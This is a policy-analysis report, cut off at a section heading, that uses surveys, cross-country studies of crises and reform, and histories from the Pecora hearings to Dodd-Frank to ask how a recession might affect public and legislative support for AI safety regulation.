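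But like comparisons between American states, the panel would not detect an effect if the recession frightened everyone equally, including people whose jobs were safe. The results on trust suggest that people respond more to the national economy than to the local one. So the panel is good evidence against the idea that personal hardship makes people less concerned about distant risks, but weaker evidence against the idea that a national slump does.

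Evensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "Finite Pool of Worry" and COVID-19 on UK Climate Change Perceptions*, surveyed a British panel of 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, when the pandemic had caused the deepest fall in British output on record. They found little sign that concern about climate change had dropped, even though the shock hit the whole country. However, the government was paying most of the wages of millions of workers at the time, so many people had not yet felt the recession in their own incomes.

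Some of the disagreement also comes from measuring different things. Google searches measure attention. Questions about the most important issue measure rank, so an issue can fall just because another has risen. In the OECD's 2025 survey, people named the three biggest issues facing their country. A third of people in households where someone had recently lost a job named unemployment, compared with a fifth of other people. Someone who names unemployment has one fewer answer left for the environment, but may be as worried about the environment as before.

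A recession could easily reduce the attention that AI safety gets without making people oppose it. The public may then still accept a law to reduce AI risk, but politicians are less likely to spend time on a law that no voter is asking for.

The climate evidence therefore supports a fairly weak version of the worry. A slump probably makes people pay less attention to distant risks for a while. What leading politicians tell their supporters seems to affect people's beliefs at least as much. Supporters of both main American parties now have similar views on AI regulation, but they could split if one party blamed AI safety rules for a recession.

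### Whether distrustful people want AI regulated

Political distrust would harm AI regulation most directly if people who distrust the government also didn't want it to regulate AI. The best evidence on this comes from Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025.

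Most of the survey was a conjoint experiment, in which researchers infer what people want from their choices between packages of features. Each respondent saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed either to make people safer from AI or to strengthen innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. A computer chose the features at random, so if people picked safety proposals more often, it had to be because of the safety aim.

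Respondents chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. This understates their preference, because both proposals had the same aim in roughly 43% of pairs. When one proposal offered safety and the other innovation, respondents chose safety about 61% of the time. The other features mattered only about a quarter as much. The table shows how the gaps differed between countries, and asterisks mark gaps that could plausibly be zero.

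| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| Germany | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| United States | 17 | 3 | 0* |
| South Africa | 14 | −3* | 7 |
| Brazil | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| India | 3* | 2* | 5 |
| China | 1* | 10 | −4 |

Before the experiment, respondents also rated how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, from 1 to 7. The average was 5.3, and it was above the midpoint in every country. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high trust in their government scored only 0.12 points higher than those with low trust, after allowing for factors such as age, income, education and attitudes to AI. That difference is too small to distinguish from zero, and even at the top of the margin of error it would be less than 0.3. Seeing AI as risky made a much larger difference, 0.63 points. Left-wing and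 right-wing people hardly differed.

This is evidence against the claim that falling trust would erode support for AI rules. If a severe downturn moved one person in ten from high trust to low trust, and the gap of 0.12 were entirely the effect of trust, average support for regulation would fall by about 0.01 on a seven-point scale. That shift in trust is larger than Algan and colleagues' figures suggest.

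Part of the explanation may be that people in the survey who distrusted their government also tended to distrust technology companies and to see AI as a greater risk. They doubt the regulator but still think the companies need one. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) found a similar pattern around the world. In countries where people trust each other less, they want more regulation, even when they know their government is corrupt. By that logic, a crisis that destroyed trust on the Russian scale might increase demand for AI rules while leaving the country with officials less fit to write them.

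People with more trust in government had a stronger preference for government, rather than AI companies, to write the rules. If a government lost the public's trust, people might therefore support AI regulation just as much but be more open to letting companies regulate themselves, which the companies would be glad to do.

This evidence all compares different people at one moment, so it can't show what happens when a person loses trust. It also can't show what would happen in a recession, because Lundgren and Tallberg did their survey in the middle of an AI boom. They asked people how satisfied they were with the national economy and their household's finances, but left both out of their model of support for regulation.

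In the model, people with high incomes for their country scored 0.62 higher on support for regulation than those with low incomes, five times the gap for trust. That fits the theory that richer people will pay more for safety. A downturn would lower support for AI rules if losing income made people think like those who had always had less, but it may not, because rich and poor people differ in many ways that a pay cut doesn't change. In the experiment itself, a small elite with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs cared less about safety relative to innovation than people with none of these advantages.

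### When safety has a price

None of the proposals in the experiment came with a stated economic cost, such as job losses, higher taxes or smaller pensions, so respondents could choose safety without having to accept one. They would view a slowdown policy very differently in a recession.

The section on the workplace may even have encouraged people to think the opposite. Before choosing, respondents read that AI could bring productivity and economic growth, but that some people feared it would replace many jobs. Someone worried about unemployment could reasonably have picked "safety" as the option that protects jobs. If a limit on AI training had just put construction workers and engineers out of work, the same person might pick "innovation" to protect jobs.

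Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India put less weight on safety because economic growth still matters more to them. If so, a recession could move opinion in richer countries in the same direction. But China and India are also distinctive in other ways, and Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI.

Other polls mention a tradeoff, although usually a mild one. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, 80% of Americans said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. That 80% included most Republicans and most Democrats. Another 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. But people who never wanted faster AI give up little by accepting slower AI, and the poll doesn't show how many would still support the rules if they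 meant a 2% pay cut.

Climate research gives an idea of the answer. *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve, 2013) reports a conjoint experiment in France, Germany, Britain and the United States in which each hypothetical treaty had a monthly cost for the average household. Support fell steadily as the cost rose. It was higher when more countries took part, which suggests that people resent paying for a benefit that others get for free.

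An AI version of this experiment would be cheap to run and more informative than any existing survey. It would need to vary the number of jobs lost, the cost to a household and the size of the risk avoided. Ideally, researchers would also interview some of the same people again after economic conditions had changed. Until someone does this, the safest reading is that most people in Western countries want AI to be safe and would accept slower progress, but nobody knows how much money they would give up for that safety.

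People also seem to want more protection from economic trouble than they expect to get. In the OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026), only 41% thought their government would properly support people hit by an economic crisis. In a separate OECD survey, about 70% wanted their government to do more for people's economic security. A slowdown policy that compensated the people it hurt would at least meet an existing demand.

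### Whom people trust to regulate AI

People can want AI rules without expecting good ones. In an OECD survey, 42% of people thought their government was likely to regulate new technologies such as AI appropriately. This is slightly more than the 40% who trust their government in general, but well below the 51% who think public institutions would be ready to protect lives in a large emergency. Only 34% were confident that their government properly balances the interests of current and future generations. In countries surveyed in both 2023 and 2025, this share fell from 38% to 35%, even though overall trust held steady.

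Americans are more doubtful. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center found that 62% of US adults had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively. In the same survey, 58% worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it would go too far. Many Americans therefore want more regulation but expect the government to do it badly. Their support could help a law pass, but the law could be harder to enforce in a downturn, because people who expect a regulator to fail may not defend its budget when money is short.

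Another Pew report, *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), found large differences across 25 countries in whether people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In India 89% did, but in Greece only 22% did, close to the 24% of Greeks who trust their government. In places like Greece, distrust of politicians seems to carry over to AI regulation. If so, a downturn that lowered political trust would probably also lower trust in AI regulators, even if people wanted regulation just as much.

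That faith might depend more on how governments make decisions than on economics. In the OECD's data, people with above-average confidence that their government bases decisions on the best available evidence were 6 percentage points more likely to trust it. For confidence that it would support people in an economic crisis, the figure was about 3 points. These are correlations, and people who already like a government tend to think well of everything it does. But they suggest that a government could win back some trust by showing how it tests AI systems and why it allows or forbids them, regardless of the state of the economy.

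Trust is even lower between countries. Pew found that across the 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Any agreement to limit the most advanced AI would depend mainly on the United States and China. They were also the only two of Lundgren and Tallberg's seven countries where people did not prefer international rules to national ones, and both economies were growing at the time.

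## Statistical tests of whether crises lead to reform

Public demand for AI rules has little effect if parliament can't agree on any. Economists have tested whether governments change their policies more or less after a crisis, usually with data on dozens of countries over several decades. Their results differ, partly because they define "reform" and "crisis" differently.

### How researchers measure reform

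The standard measure of financial reform covers 91 countries from 1973 to 2005. It gives each country seven yearly scores between 0 and 1, based on a fixed set of questions, such as whether the government capped interest rates or kept foreign banks out. Six of the scores mostly rise when the state intervenes less, for instance by selling a bank it owns or letting money cross the border freely. The seventh, for bank supervision, rises when the state does more, for instance by adopting Basel I, an international agreement on how much capital banks must hold.

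Other researchers have built similar scores for tariffs, farm prices, telecoms, electricity and job protection, and there too "reform" usually means fewer rules. Duval, Furceri and Miethe (2018), in *The Needle in the Haystack*, instead went through the OECD's regular surveys of 26 rich countries from 1970 to 2013 and recorded every major change in labour and product-market rules. This dates each reform precisely, but they analysed only the changes that reduced regulation.

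AI governance would mostly add rules, whereas these studies mostly count removing rules as reform. A finding that crises lead to reform may therefore mean that governments in a crisis remove the sort of rule that AI governance needs, and governments may still have been passing new regulations where crises are found to block reform. There are exceptions, such as the telecoms and electricity score that Gokmen and colleagues use. It goes up when a country creates an independent licensing authority, which is quite like setting up an AI regulator.

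The result can also depend on which index is used. *The Political Economy of Structural Reform*, an OECD study of 21 countries, found that economic crises were one of the drivers of reform. But Duval and colleagues point out that another team, using different indices, found no such effect in labour and product markets.

### Voters and parliaments after a financial crisis

Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2013), in *Resolving Debt Overhang*, studied how a crisis might block reform by changing politics. They looked at 70 countries between 1975 and 2010, and counted banking crises, currency collapses, government defaults and very high inflation as financial crises.

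For voters, they used about 250,000 World Values Survey interviews in which people in 60 countries placed themselves on a scale from left to right. They compared the five years before each crisis with the five years after. The share of people in the centre fell after three of the four kinds of crisis. The shares at both extremes grew after banking and currency crises, while the growth was mostly on the right after inflation crises and on the left after debt crises. These are simple averages from patchy surveys, so the before and after groups may contain different countries.

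They found that earlier crises in the United States had barely moved voters towards the extremes, perhaps because most of those crises were mild. The 2008 crisis was more severe, and between 2007 and 2012 the share of Americans who told Gallup they were conservative on economic issues rose from 40% to 46%, while the share who said they were liberal rose from 18% to 20%.

The data on parliaments are much more complete. The table shows what changed after banking crises, controlling for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected every country in the same year. An asterisk marks an estimate too uncertain to rule out no change.

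| | Average | Change after a banking crisis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governing parties' share of the vote | 56% | −6.8 points |
| Opposition parties' share of the vote | 37% | +7.8 points |
| Chance that two random members of parliament are from different parties | 56% | +6.6 points |
| The same chance within the governing coalition | 20% | +2.5 points* |
| Ideological distance between the main parties (0 to 2) | 0.61 | +0.10* |

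Fragmentation clearly rose, but the evidence that the parties moved further apart ideologically is weaker. Even governments that took office after the crisis had less support, so voters were not just punishing whoever had been in charge.

Mian and colleagues made the same comparison for terrorist attacks that killed at least 50 people. Governing parties' vote share was about 10 points higher afterwards, and ideological distance seemed to shrink, though there were few cases and the researchers treat the result as tentative. They suggest that a financial crisis hurts some groups, particularly debtors, much more than others, while an attack seems to threaten everyone. If that's right, a deadly AI accident might unite a parliament, whereas an AI investment bust would divide it.

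### Whether weaker governments reform less

There is much less evidence that this weakness reduces reform. Mian and colleagues tested each of the seven financial scores against each of the four kinds of crisis. Of the 28 comparisons, 16 showed a reliable change, but the changes were small, typically well under 0.1. For comparison, adopting Basel I raises the supervision score by about 0.33.

After banking crises, governments tightened credit controls, made it harder for new banks to enter the market and owned more of the banking system. The score for each of these three areas fell by 0.04 to 0.05. The supervision score rose by 0.07, and the score for securities markets rose by 0.04.

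When the researchers combined all seven scores into one index running from 0 to 21, these changes nearly cancelled out, and the index fell by only 0.13. They took this as a sign that little reform had happened. But stricter supervision is the change most like an AI safety rule, and the supervision score rose by about a fifth as much as it would have from adopting Basel I. The index also counts stricter supervision as a step towards free markets. Counting it as a step away from them would make the fall 0.56, which is still small but more than four times as large.

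They also looked for big changes, defined as moves of at least 2 points in either direction on the 21-point index in one year. These happen in about 4% of years. The chance was 0.2 percentage points higher in the years after a banking crisis, but the margin of error runs from about −4.5 to +4.9 percentage points, so banking crises might have eliminated big changes or more than doubled their frequency.

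Weak governments seemed to make fewer big changes. In the five years after a crisis of any kind, each extra percentage point of the governing parties' vote share was associated with a 0.24-percentage-point higher chance of a big change in a given year. Losing 6.8 points of the vote would therefore lower the chance by about 1.6 points, a large drop relative to the usual 4%. This is a correlation, and whatever weakens a government might also make reform harder. Neither ideological distance nor fragmentation was reliably linked with reform. This suggests that thin majorities are a bigger obstacle to AI policy than bitter disagreement between parties.

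Mian and colleagues became more cautious in their conclusion over time. In the abstract of their 2012 working paper, they wrote that polarisation and fragmentation result in stalemate and so make meaningful reform less likely. In the abstract of the 2014 published version, they called the evidence on gridlock and reform "less clear-cut", although they still wrote in its first sentence that these political changes reduce the likelihood of major financial reforms. The paper is good evidence that governments get weaker after financial crises, but not that they then reform less.

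Mian and colleagues also argued that when a divided legislature makes help harder to get, well-organised groups get it first. In 2008, American banks and indebted homeowners both lobbied Congress for rescue. The banks quickly got a huge sum, while the mortgage relief was smaller and largely failed. After an AI investment bust, AI companies and their lenders would probably be much better organised than the people who want AI regulated.

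### Studies that find more reform

*Do Crises Induce Reform?* (Drazen and Easterly, 2001) found support for the crisis-reform hypothesis only for extremely high inflation and extreme black-market premiums, where foreign currency costs far more on the street than at the official rate. Countries with extreme values of these measures later did better than countries with only moderately high values. The paper did not find this pattern for large budget deficits, large current-account deficits or falling output per head. An AI bust would most likely bring falling output, so the paper's evidence for the hypothesis comes from a different kind of crisis.

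Alesina and colleagues did find an effect for budget deficits. They counted a country as in crisis if its deficit was above 4.75% of GDP, which put it in the worst quarter of their data for 1960 to 2003. A crisis lowered the next year's deficit by about 1.5% of GDP in countries without a directly elected president, and by about 3.4% in countries with one. In a crisis, governments whose party had a majority in the legislature also cut the deficit faster at first, by 2.7% of GDP compared with 1.6% for other governments, but this difference had disappeared by the third year.

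Governments cut deficits more when they were new in office, by about 0.2% of GDP for each extra year left before the next election. This was true with or without a crisis, so supporters of an AI law might do better to wait for an election than for a crisis.

The study by Duval and colleagues is the most relevant to an ordinary downturn. Researchers can get different answers depending on which possible causes of reform they include, and 25 possible causes give over 33 million combinations. Duval and colleagues therefore averaged over a very large number of combinations and estimated the probability that each cause belongs in the explanation. They gave each cause about a 15% chance beforehand, so only an estimate above that supports including it.

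| Possible cause | Job protection, permanent staff | Job protection, temporary staff | Product markets | Unemployment benefits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High unemployment | 84% | 7% | 18% | 13% |
| Deep recession | 9% | 92% | 4% | 3% |
| Financial crisis | 4% | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| Similar reforms abroad | 3% | 70% | 99.8% | 3% |

Economic downturns are associated with looser job protection, but their link with reform in the other two areas is weak. A financial crisis seems to have no effect beyond that of the unemployment and recession that come with it. Other countries' actions predicted product market reform far better than the state of the economy did. If AI rules spread in a similar way, a government's decision could depend more on whether neighbouring countries have passed a law than on whether its own country is in recession.

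Higher unemployment is associated with major cuts in job protection for permanent staff, but this mostly reflects differences between countries. When unemployment is 10 percentage points higher, the chance of such a cut each year is 5 points higher, compared with an average chance of about 4%. When Duval and colleagues compared each country with its own average and removed worldwide trends, the probability for unemployment fell from 84% to 8%, while that for weak growth rose from 11% to about 18%. Countries with chronically high unemployment loosened job protection more often, which doesn't show that a sudden rise in unemployment makes a government act. The researchers do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

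In *Crises, What Crises?*, Campos, Hsiao and Nugent tested whether political crises lead to more reform than economic ones in more than 100 countries between 1950 and 2000. According to Duval and colleagues, the paper found that political crises had more influence on trade and labour reform.

Even a government that can pass a reform in a downturn has an electoral reason not to. Alesina and Furceri (2020) found that voters punish governments for reforms made while the economy is shrinking, and often reward them for reforms made while it is growing. Voters seem to judge a reform by the current economy, before the reform has had time to work. A government that wanted to slow AI development would therefore face less electoral risk during a boom, but that is also when AI companies are most powerful.

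### Financial crises that bring more regulation

*Financial crises and liberalization* (Saka, Campos and colleagues, 2020) used financial scores that the economists Denk and Gomes had extended to 2015 for 43 countries, so that it could include the years after the 2008 crisis, and older scores for the rest. It also reversed the supervision score, so stricter supervision counts as less liberalisation. In its sample of more than 90 countries, every type of financial crisis led to more state intervention. The effect was strongest after government defaults and fairly modest after banking crises.

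Financial markets became less free for about two years after a banking crisis, as governments took over banks and restricted credit and the movement of money abroad. Liberalisation then resumed, and within another two to four years the affected countries had caught up with those that had no crisis. Ten years after the crisis, some had freer markets than the countries without one.

Emergency measures such as bank takeovers are meant to end, so this doesn't show that a permanent AI regulator would disappear as quickly. Still, the state's extra involvement faded in every area measured, including supervision. AI rules that a government passes in the panic after a bust might need defending a few years later, when investors are optimistic again.

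The European Union may be different, since its financial markets were no freer in 2015, after two major crises, than around 2000. But when Saka and colleagues tested EU countries separately, they did not find enough evidence of either the initial reversal or the recovery.

In a VoxEU article, they used the timing to test whether political gridlock explains the reversals. They reasoned that the reversals should last if fragmented parliaments were to blame. The reversals didn't last, which is evidence against gridlock, but it isn't decisive because Funke and colleagues found that the political damage from financial crises mostly fades too.

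Democracies and autocracies also respond differently to crises. Gokmen and colleagues studied 306 crises in 70 countries between 1973 and 2006 and found that the move away from free markets came from autocracies. They think autocrats who fear being overthrown protect the businesses that support them. China's government might respond to a crisis by shielding its big AI companies from competition, which could mean tighter or looser control over how they build AI.

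### The circularity problem

Someone who believes that crises cause reform can explain away any crisis that didn't lead to reform by saying it wasn't severe enough. The hypothesis then can't be proven wrong, because nobody knows whether a crisis was severe enough until reform has followed.

A related problem is that a crisis is often the failure of a policy, and governments change failing policies. Alesina and colleagues admit that a country without a large deficit has no need to bring one under control. Very large deficits also tend to shrink without reform, for example when a war ends, so a study that measures reform by the size of the deficit may mistake these declines for reform.

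Researchers can avoid the first problem by defining a crisis before looking at what the government did next. Gokmen and colleagues do this by counting inflation as a crisis once it reaches 20% a year, and by dating banking crises from events such as bank runs that force closures or takeovers. Easterly and Drazen also partly avoid the problem of bad numbers improving by themselves, by comparing extreme cases with moderate ones. If inflation were only drifting back towards normal, the countries with the highest inflation would usually still have somewhat higher inflation afterwards than the moderate cases, but theirs was lower.

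Even with fixed definitions, part of the apparent policy response is built into the definition of a crisis, because a government takeover of a bank can mark the start of a banking crisis and also lowers the score for private ownership of banks. The supervision score doesn't have this problem. Policy changes could also be causing the crises, since freeing financial markets too quickly can lead to one. Saka and colleagues cite a study by Pepinsky that used a method designed to rule this out and found that currency crises led developing countries to restrict the movement of money across their borders.

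The ideal test of how a crisis would affect an AI safety law would look at reforms that have little to do with the crisis's cause. Gokmen and colleagues come closest, because besides banking they cover farm prices, tariffs, telecoms and electricity, which a bank failure or a default doesn't directly put on the agenda. In democracies, they found no significant effect of financial crises on reform in either direction.

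## Case histories of crises that brought reform and crises that did not

An average effect close to zero could mean that crises don't matter for reform, or that they help some reforms and stop others. Case histories can help tell these possibilities apart, because they show when the market fell, when legislators lost interest and what changed their minds.

### Wall Street after 1929

American shares lost about $26 billion in value between September and November 1929, and by 1932 nearly a quarter of workers were unemployed, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Subcommittee on Senate Resolutions 84 and 239 (The Pecora Committee)*. Thousands of banks closed, yet Congress took three and a half years to pass a major law on selling shares. President Herbert Hoover first asked banks to enforce their own rules. In 1932 he asked senators to investigate the stock market because he had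 heard that speculators were planning to drive prices down. The first witness, New York Stock Exchange president Richard Whitney, told the senators, "The Exchange is a perfect institution," according to the SEC Historical Society's *431 Days*.

The inquiry achieved little for eleven months, because bankers refused to hand over their records and witnesses easily dodged questions. In January 1933 the committee hired a former New York prosecutor, Ferdinand Pecora, who used subpoenas to get the records. Charles Mitchell, who ran the country's second-largest bank, admitted to Pecora that he had earned $1.2 million in 1929 and had sold shares to a relative at a loss to avoid income tax. His bank had also raised $50 million from investors without telling them that the money would go into Cuban sugar companies that had defaulted on the bank's loans. Mitchell had broken no law, but he soon resigned.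 Newspapers put the hearings on their front pages day after day.

New bank runs were spreading at the same time, and in March 1933 Franklin Roosevelt took office with large majorities in Congress. The Securities Act, which made companies tell investors the facts about shares they were selling, became law in May. The Glass-Steagall Act followed in June, and also created federal insurance for bank deposits. The bank runs and Roosevelt's majorities make it hard to say how much Pecora contributed to these laws.

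Reformers had several drafts to choose from. According to *Securities Regulation*, the Senate and House passed rival versions of the Securities Act, and the House version prevailed. Samuel Untermyer, who had led a congressional inquiry into Wall Street two decades earlier, drafted a bill to regulate stock exchanges, but Roosevelt thought it too weak.

The administration's own exchange bill reached Congress in February 1934, after the panic had ended and Wall Street had had time to organise. Whitney ran a huge lobbying campaign against it, as the SEC Historical Society describes, and Congress made many compromises. One moved enforcement from the Federal Trade Commission, which business thought too harsh, to a new agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Another left the Federal Reserve to decide how much investors could borrow to buy shares, though such borrowing had been a chief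 cause of the crash. The House passed the bill 281 to 84, according to Voteview's *73rd Congress > House > Vote 102*. Time reported that the House took 20 minutes to approve the final text, after four months of bitter wrangling.

These reforms lasted. The SEC and deposit insurance still exist, and Congress didn't repeal the separation of commercial from investment banks until 1999.

Congress reformed what the public blamed for the Depression, which was only part of what had gone wrong. Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, argues that fraud and market manipulation were not widespread before the crash, and that the Depression came mainly from disastrous monetary policy. Romano is a long-standing critic of federal securities law, but few economists would dispute the point about monetary policy.

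### The London Economic Conference

The same depression produced no agreement between countries. On 12 June 1933, four days before Roosevelt signed Glass-Steagall, delegates from 64 countries met in London to discuss trade, prices, credit and exchange rates. They had planned to talk for twelve weeks but broke up after less than seven. *The London Monetary and Economic Conference of 1933* (Edwards, 2017) explains why the talks ended early.

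France still tied its currency to gold, and its exporters were losing business to countries that had let their currencies fall. France refused to discuss lower tariffs until the dollar and the pound were stable, so the Americans, British and French held private talks alongside the conference. Britain suggested fixing the pound at $3.75, while the Americans asked for $4.25 and expected to settle at $4.00 to $4.10. Each wanted its own currency to be cheap, but their proposals were close enough for a compromise.

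Roosevelt, however, wanted American prices to rise, and a fixed exchange rate would have made that harder. On 3 July he rejected any temporary currency deal in a message to the conference, mocking the "old fetishes of so-called international bankers". The conference closed on 27 July without achieving any of its goals.

The refusal probably helped the United States. Roosevelt later devalued the dollar from $20.67 to $35 per ounce of gold, and gold flowed into the country. Edwards notes that most scholars of the Depression think the resulting growth in the money supply was crucial to the American recovery. A government that needs to rescue its own economy may have good reasons to avoid binding international commitments. If the United States and China were discussing limits on AI during a slump, either might decide that it needed AI investment more than an agreement.

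Blame mattered in London too. In *International Policy Coordination*, Eichengreen (2013) observes that governments explained the slump in different ways but all blamed foreigners. An angry public is much more likely to push its legislature to punish bankers at home than to push for concessions to the countries it blames.

### The dot-com bust and Sarbanes-Oxley

The closest precedent for an AI investment bust is the collapse of technology shares that began in March 2000. The recession that followed was mild and lasted eight months, though employment kept falling into 2002. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which President George W. Bush called the most far-reaching reform of American business since Franklin Roosevelt's time.

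The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee auditors. It also stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audited, made chief executives certify their companies' accounts, banned most company loans to executives and increased the penalties for fraud. The final votes were 423 to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate.

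A fall in share prices alone does not seem to have been enough to bring tough reform. In 2000 the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, tried to impose tough limits on auditors' consulting work, but members of both parties backed the accountants and he had to settle for a weaker rule. By the time the SEC adopted it that November, the Nasdaq had fallen by more than a third from its peak.

Accounting frauds then changed the politics. The energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001 after revealing that its accounts were false, and congressional committees rushed to hold hearings. The House passed a fairly mild bill by 334 votes to 90 in April 2002, but the Senate's bill stalled in committee. Shares fell steeply that spring, yet on 10 June the New York Times reported that enthusiasm for reform was waning.

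On 26 June the public learned of a much larger fraud at WorldCom, a telecoms company. On 15 July the Senate voted 97 to 0 for a stronger bill than the House's, and Bush signed the final version on 30 July, 34 days after the scandal broke. An industry newspaper that Romano cites wrote that the accountants' lobbying had effectively stopped the day the WorldCom fraud became public.

This sequence suggests that the frauds did more to bring about reform than the fall in share prices, though the fall surely helped. The S&P 500, a broad index of American shares, lost more than a third of its value in the year to July 2002, and senators cited the falling market as a reason to act. Millions of voters had lost savings, and the frauds gave them someone to blame. The proportion of Americans with a lot of confidence in big business dropped from 28% to 20% in a year, although Romano finds that this measure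 tends to follow share prices even without scandals.

Other crashes fit this pattern, but not perfectly. In October 1987 shares had their largest one-day fall up to that time, but there was no comparable scandal, and Congress passed no major reform. But in 1921, during a severe recession, Congress regulated trading in grain futures, also without a scandal. Farmers were furious about low prices and blamed speculators, although the real cause was a glut of grain. So people need someone to blame, though not necessarily for fraud.

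Crashes also tend to expose fraud, because a company can hide losses by raising more money while its shares are rising but not once they fall. An AI investment bust might do the same, especially among companies that buy from and invest in one another. Congress would then probably concentrate on accounting and debt.

In 2002, however, reformers also got several measures into law that had little to do with Enron. Levitt and his former chief accountant gave Democrats proposals that the two men had promoted for years. Senator Charles Schumer added the ban on executive loans on the Senate floor without debate. Congress also passed a campaign finance law that had been stalled before the scandal, although political donations had not caused Enron's collapse. Supporters of an AI safety law might do the same if they had a bill drafted and could connect it to the disgraced companies.

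AI rules proposed as amendments to a crisis bill would compete with many other proposals. Senators wanted to add more than 90 amendments to Sarbanes-Oxley, some on matters as distant as bankruptcy law. The Senate then voted to limit debate, which ruled out any amendment that wasn't closely tied to the bill. An unrelated AI rule would have failed at this point.

Speed also had drawbacks. Romano argues that Congress ignored research suggesting that several of the new rules wouldn't help investors, and that the rules burdened small companies. In one survey, firms with sales under $25 million expected to spend about 0.9% of sales on the new checks, against 0.06% for firms with sales over $5 billion, though only ten small firms replied. In *Criticizing the Critics*, Brown (2006) grants that the drafting was uneven, but thinks the law improved how companies were run and that the evidence on costs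 was not yet conclusive.

Congress has since exempted many smaller companies from the most expensive check, an outside audit of their financial controls. More recently, regulators have begun to loosen the other checks. The PCAOB eased its quality control standard for audit firms in September 2026 (Cohn, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*, 2026) and planned to close the office that represents investors (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026). The SEC was also planning to relax audit rules dating from the Enron scandal (Umesh, *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, 2026). The PCAOB still exists, but a regulator can lose much of its power without Congress abolishing it.

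### Dodd-Frank and the climate bill

The 2008 crisis allows a cleaner comparison, because the same Congress considered two large reforms during the same slump. One dealt with the banks, which voters blamed for the crisis, and the other with climate change, which was unrelated to it.

US output fell by about 4%, and unemployment reached 10% in October 2009. The Dodd-Frank Act, which President Barack Obama signed in July 2010, created a council to watch for threats to the whole financial system and a bureau to protect borrowers. It also tightened supervision of large banks, moved much derivatives trading into clearing houses and gave the government a way to wind up large financial firms that were failing. Some of these reforms had been proposed before the crash, including an agency for consumer loans, which Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, suggested in 2007.

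Even with the banks in disgrace, the bill barely passed the Senate. The vote was 60 to 39, with three Republicans in favor, and supporters had needed 60 votes to end debate. As in 2002, a fraud case came at a useful time for supporters. The SEC sued the investment bank Goldman Sachs in April 2010, shortly before the Senate took up the bill.

The climate bill sponsored by Henry Waxman and Edward Markey would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. It aimed to cut emissions by 17% from 2005 levels by 2020. The House passed it in June 2009, by 219 votes to 212. The Senate never voted on it or on a substitute, and the majority leader, Harry Reid, abandoned the effort on 22 July 2010, the day after Obama signed Dodd-Frank.

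The American cases fit well with the idea that a crisis helps the reform of whatever people blame for it. Voters blamed bankers in 1933, auditors and executives in 2002, and banks again in 2010, and each time Congress passed a law to regulate them. These examples do not establish that a crisis also crowds out all other reforms.

The second half is much weaker. The same Congress also passed the Affordable Care Act, the largest health reform in decades, although nobody blamed doctors or insurers for the crash. The House approved it in March 2010 by 219 votes to 212, the same margin as for the climate bill. Health reform did crowd out the climate bill, by using up much of the Senate's time and many senators' willingness to take risks, but Democratic leaders had chosen to put health care first.

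The Senate had also rejected climate bills while the economy was growing, by 55 votes to 43 in 2003 and by 60 to 38 in 2005. Given that record, it is surprising that a climate bill later passed one chamber, and it did so when unemployment was 9.5%.

The bill also faced obstacles in the Senate, where many Democrats came from states that produced coal or oil or had a lot of heavy industry. In the House, 44 Democrats had already voted against it. Republican politicians were turning against climate action, and the panel survey by Mildenberger and Leiserowitz suggests that this changed their voters' views too. In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the political scientist Theda Skocpol argued that much of the failure was due to the strategy of environmental groups, which had bargained with companies in Washington but had not built enough support among ordinary voters to resist the Republican backlash.

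The climate bill failed even after a disaster that people blamed on the oil industry. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and began a huge oil spill. Senators trying to pass the bill had been offering more offshore drilling in return for votes for it, and the spill made that bargain much harder to defend. Public anger at an industry helps reform pass only if the proposed reform looks like a remedy.

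The recession probably still did some harm. Capping emissions seemed to threaten jobs, and opponents' attack on the bill as a job-killing energy tax was stronger with 15 million people out of work. But the slump also helped part of the climate agenda. The stimulus law of February 2009 included about $90 billion for clean energy, and spending on wind farms created jobs.

AI safety laws could fall on either side of this divide. A cap on the size of new AI systems would be like the emissions cap, while a law that funded government testing centres would be more like the stimulus. A requirement to test models before release would cost a few rich companies money without costing most voters anything, so a recession should hurt it less than recession hurt a bill that threatened to raise everyone's energy prices.

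Dodd-Frank has weakened as memories of the crisis have faded. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $210 billion in assets, failed in 2023. In 2025 the Trump administration told the consumer bureau's staff to stop most of their work, and Congress cut the bureau's maximum funding by nearly half.

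### International coordination in 2008–09

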